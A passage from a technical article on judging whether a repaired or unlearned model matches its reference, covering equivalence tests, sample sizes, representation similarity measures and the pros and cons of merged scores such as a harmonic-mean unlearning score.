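where 0.05 is the share of answers that flipped and 0.01 is the net loss. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is therefore about −2.4 to +0.4 points. It includes zero, so there is no significant loss. The exact version of the test treats the 50 flips as coin tosses and calculates the chance of at least 30 heads, which is 10%.

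But the engineer had set an equivalence margin of two points in advance. The 90% interval, −2.2 to +0.2 points, extends beyond −2, so the test doesn't establish equivalence either.

Would more questions have helped? Singh gives the number required as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²,

where d is the flip rate and m is the margin. With d = 0.05 and m = 0.02, this is 773, so 1,000 questions might seem like plenty. However, the formula assumes that the true difference is zero, and it gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing. Both pass together only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires 1,071 questions. If the repair really did cost one point, only one point separates the true loss from the margin, and the number rises to about 3,100.

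The engineer also made these measurements, using a preservation set of 2,000 prompts:

| Measurement | Repaired model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance from reference | 10 | 40 for the damaged model, 8 to 9 for sham repairs |
| CKA with reference, last hidden layer | 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.99 for sham repairs |
| Mean KL from reference, preservation set | 0.004 nats (90% interval 0.003 to 0.005) | 0.0005 for reruns; margin of 0.01 set in advance |

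These results support some claims about the repair and refute others:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The original weights are back | False, although the distance has fallen by 75% |
| The repair recovered at least 90% of the lost accuracy | Supported |
| Accuracy is within two points of the reference's | Not established |
| Average outputs on unrelated prompts are within the margin | Supported for prompts like those tested |
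| The activations are as close to the reference's as after a sham repair | False |
| The fault will not return | Not tested |

The claim about recovered accuracy passes comfortably because the damage lowered accuracy by 42 points. Even if the repaired model is really 2.4 points worse than the reference, it has regained about 94% of the lost accuracy.

Someone who mainly needs the lost skill back could reasonably use this model, but anyone who has promised customers the same accuracy within two points needs a larger test. They should set the number of questions in advance, because adding questions until the confidence interval fits within that margin raises the chance of a false pass. The change in activations matters to anyone who reuses a classifier trained on the reference model's activations.

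### One score or several

A single score is convenient because someone choosing among fifty candidate repairs needs to rank them, and a list of separate distances doesn't give a ranking.

Merging measures may help. Wu and colleagues found that a merged score separated families of image models more sharply than any single representation measure. Their method turns each measure into a network of links between models, then updates each network using the others. This strengthens links that appear under several measures and fades weak links that appear under only one. But the score for any two models depends on which other models are in the network, and a tester with only one repaired model and one reference has no others to include. The method also merges only representation measures, so it can't show whether a model's answers are right.

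*POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Representation Unlearning Score that needs no population. It is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and CKA on the retain set. The harmonic mean limits how far one good result can make up for a bad one. Scores of 1.0 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. But a model with 0.9 for forgetting and 0.6 for retention gets the same 0.72 as one with those scores reversed, even though the two models have different faults.

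The score also depends heavily on the reference. If a retrained model is available, the forgetting score is the unlearned model's CKA with that model on the forget set. Otherwise, it is one minus its CKA with the original model. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the retrained model had a CKA of 0.86 with the original on the forgotten classes. With the original as the reference, the retrained model's forgetting score would be 0.14 and its total at most 0.25, whereas its total would be 1 with itself as the reference.

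Pooling results across tasks carries a similar risk. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling is the most sensitive way to detect a loss spread across many tasks, while testing the largest drop works best when performance drops on only one task. A targeted repair could easily harm one ability without affecting the others, so a preservation set that covers several tasks needs both tests.

A merged score is reasonable for making a shortlist, but the final decision should rest on the separate results. For a single yes-or-no verdict, requiring the repair to meet every margin is safer than averaging the measures, because an average can let good results on some measures offset a serious failure on another. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that Knopov and Shvai give for TOST. A repair that violates a margin can be accepted only if it passes that margin's test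 by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5%. However, the rule also rejects good repairs more often. A good repair with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all, so each test needs a larger sample than it would on its own.
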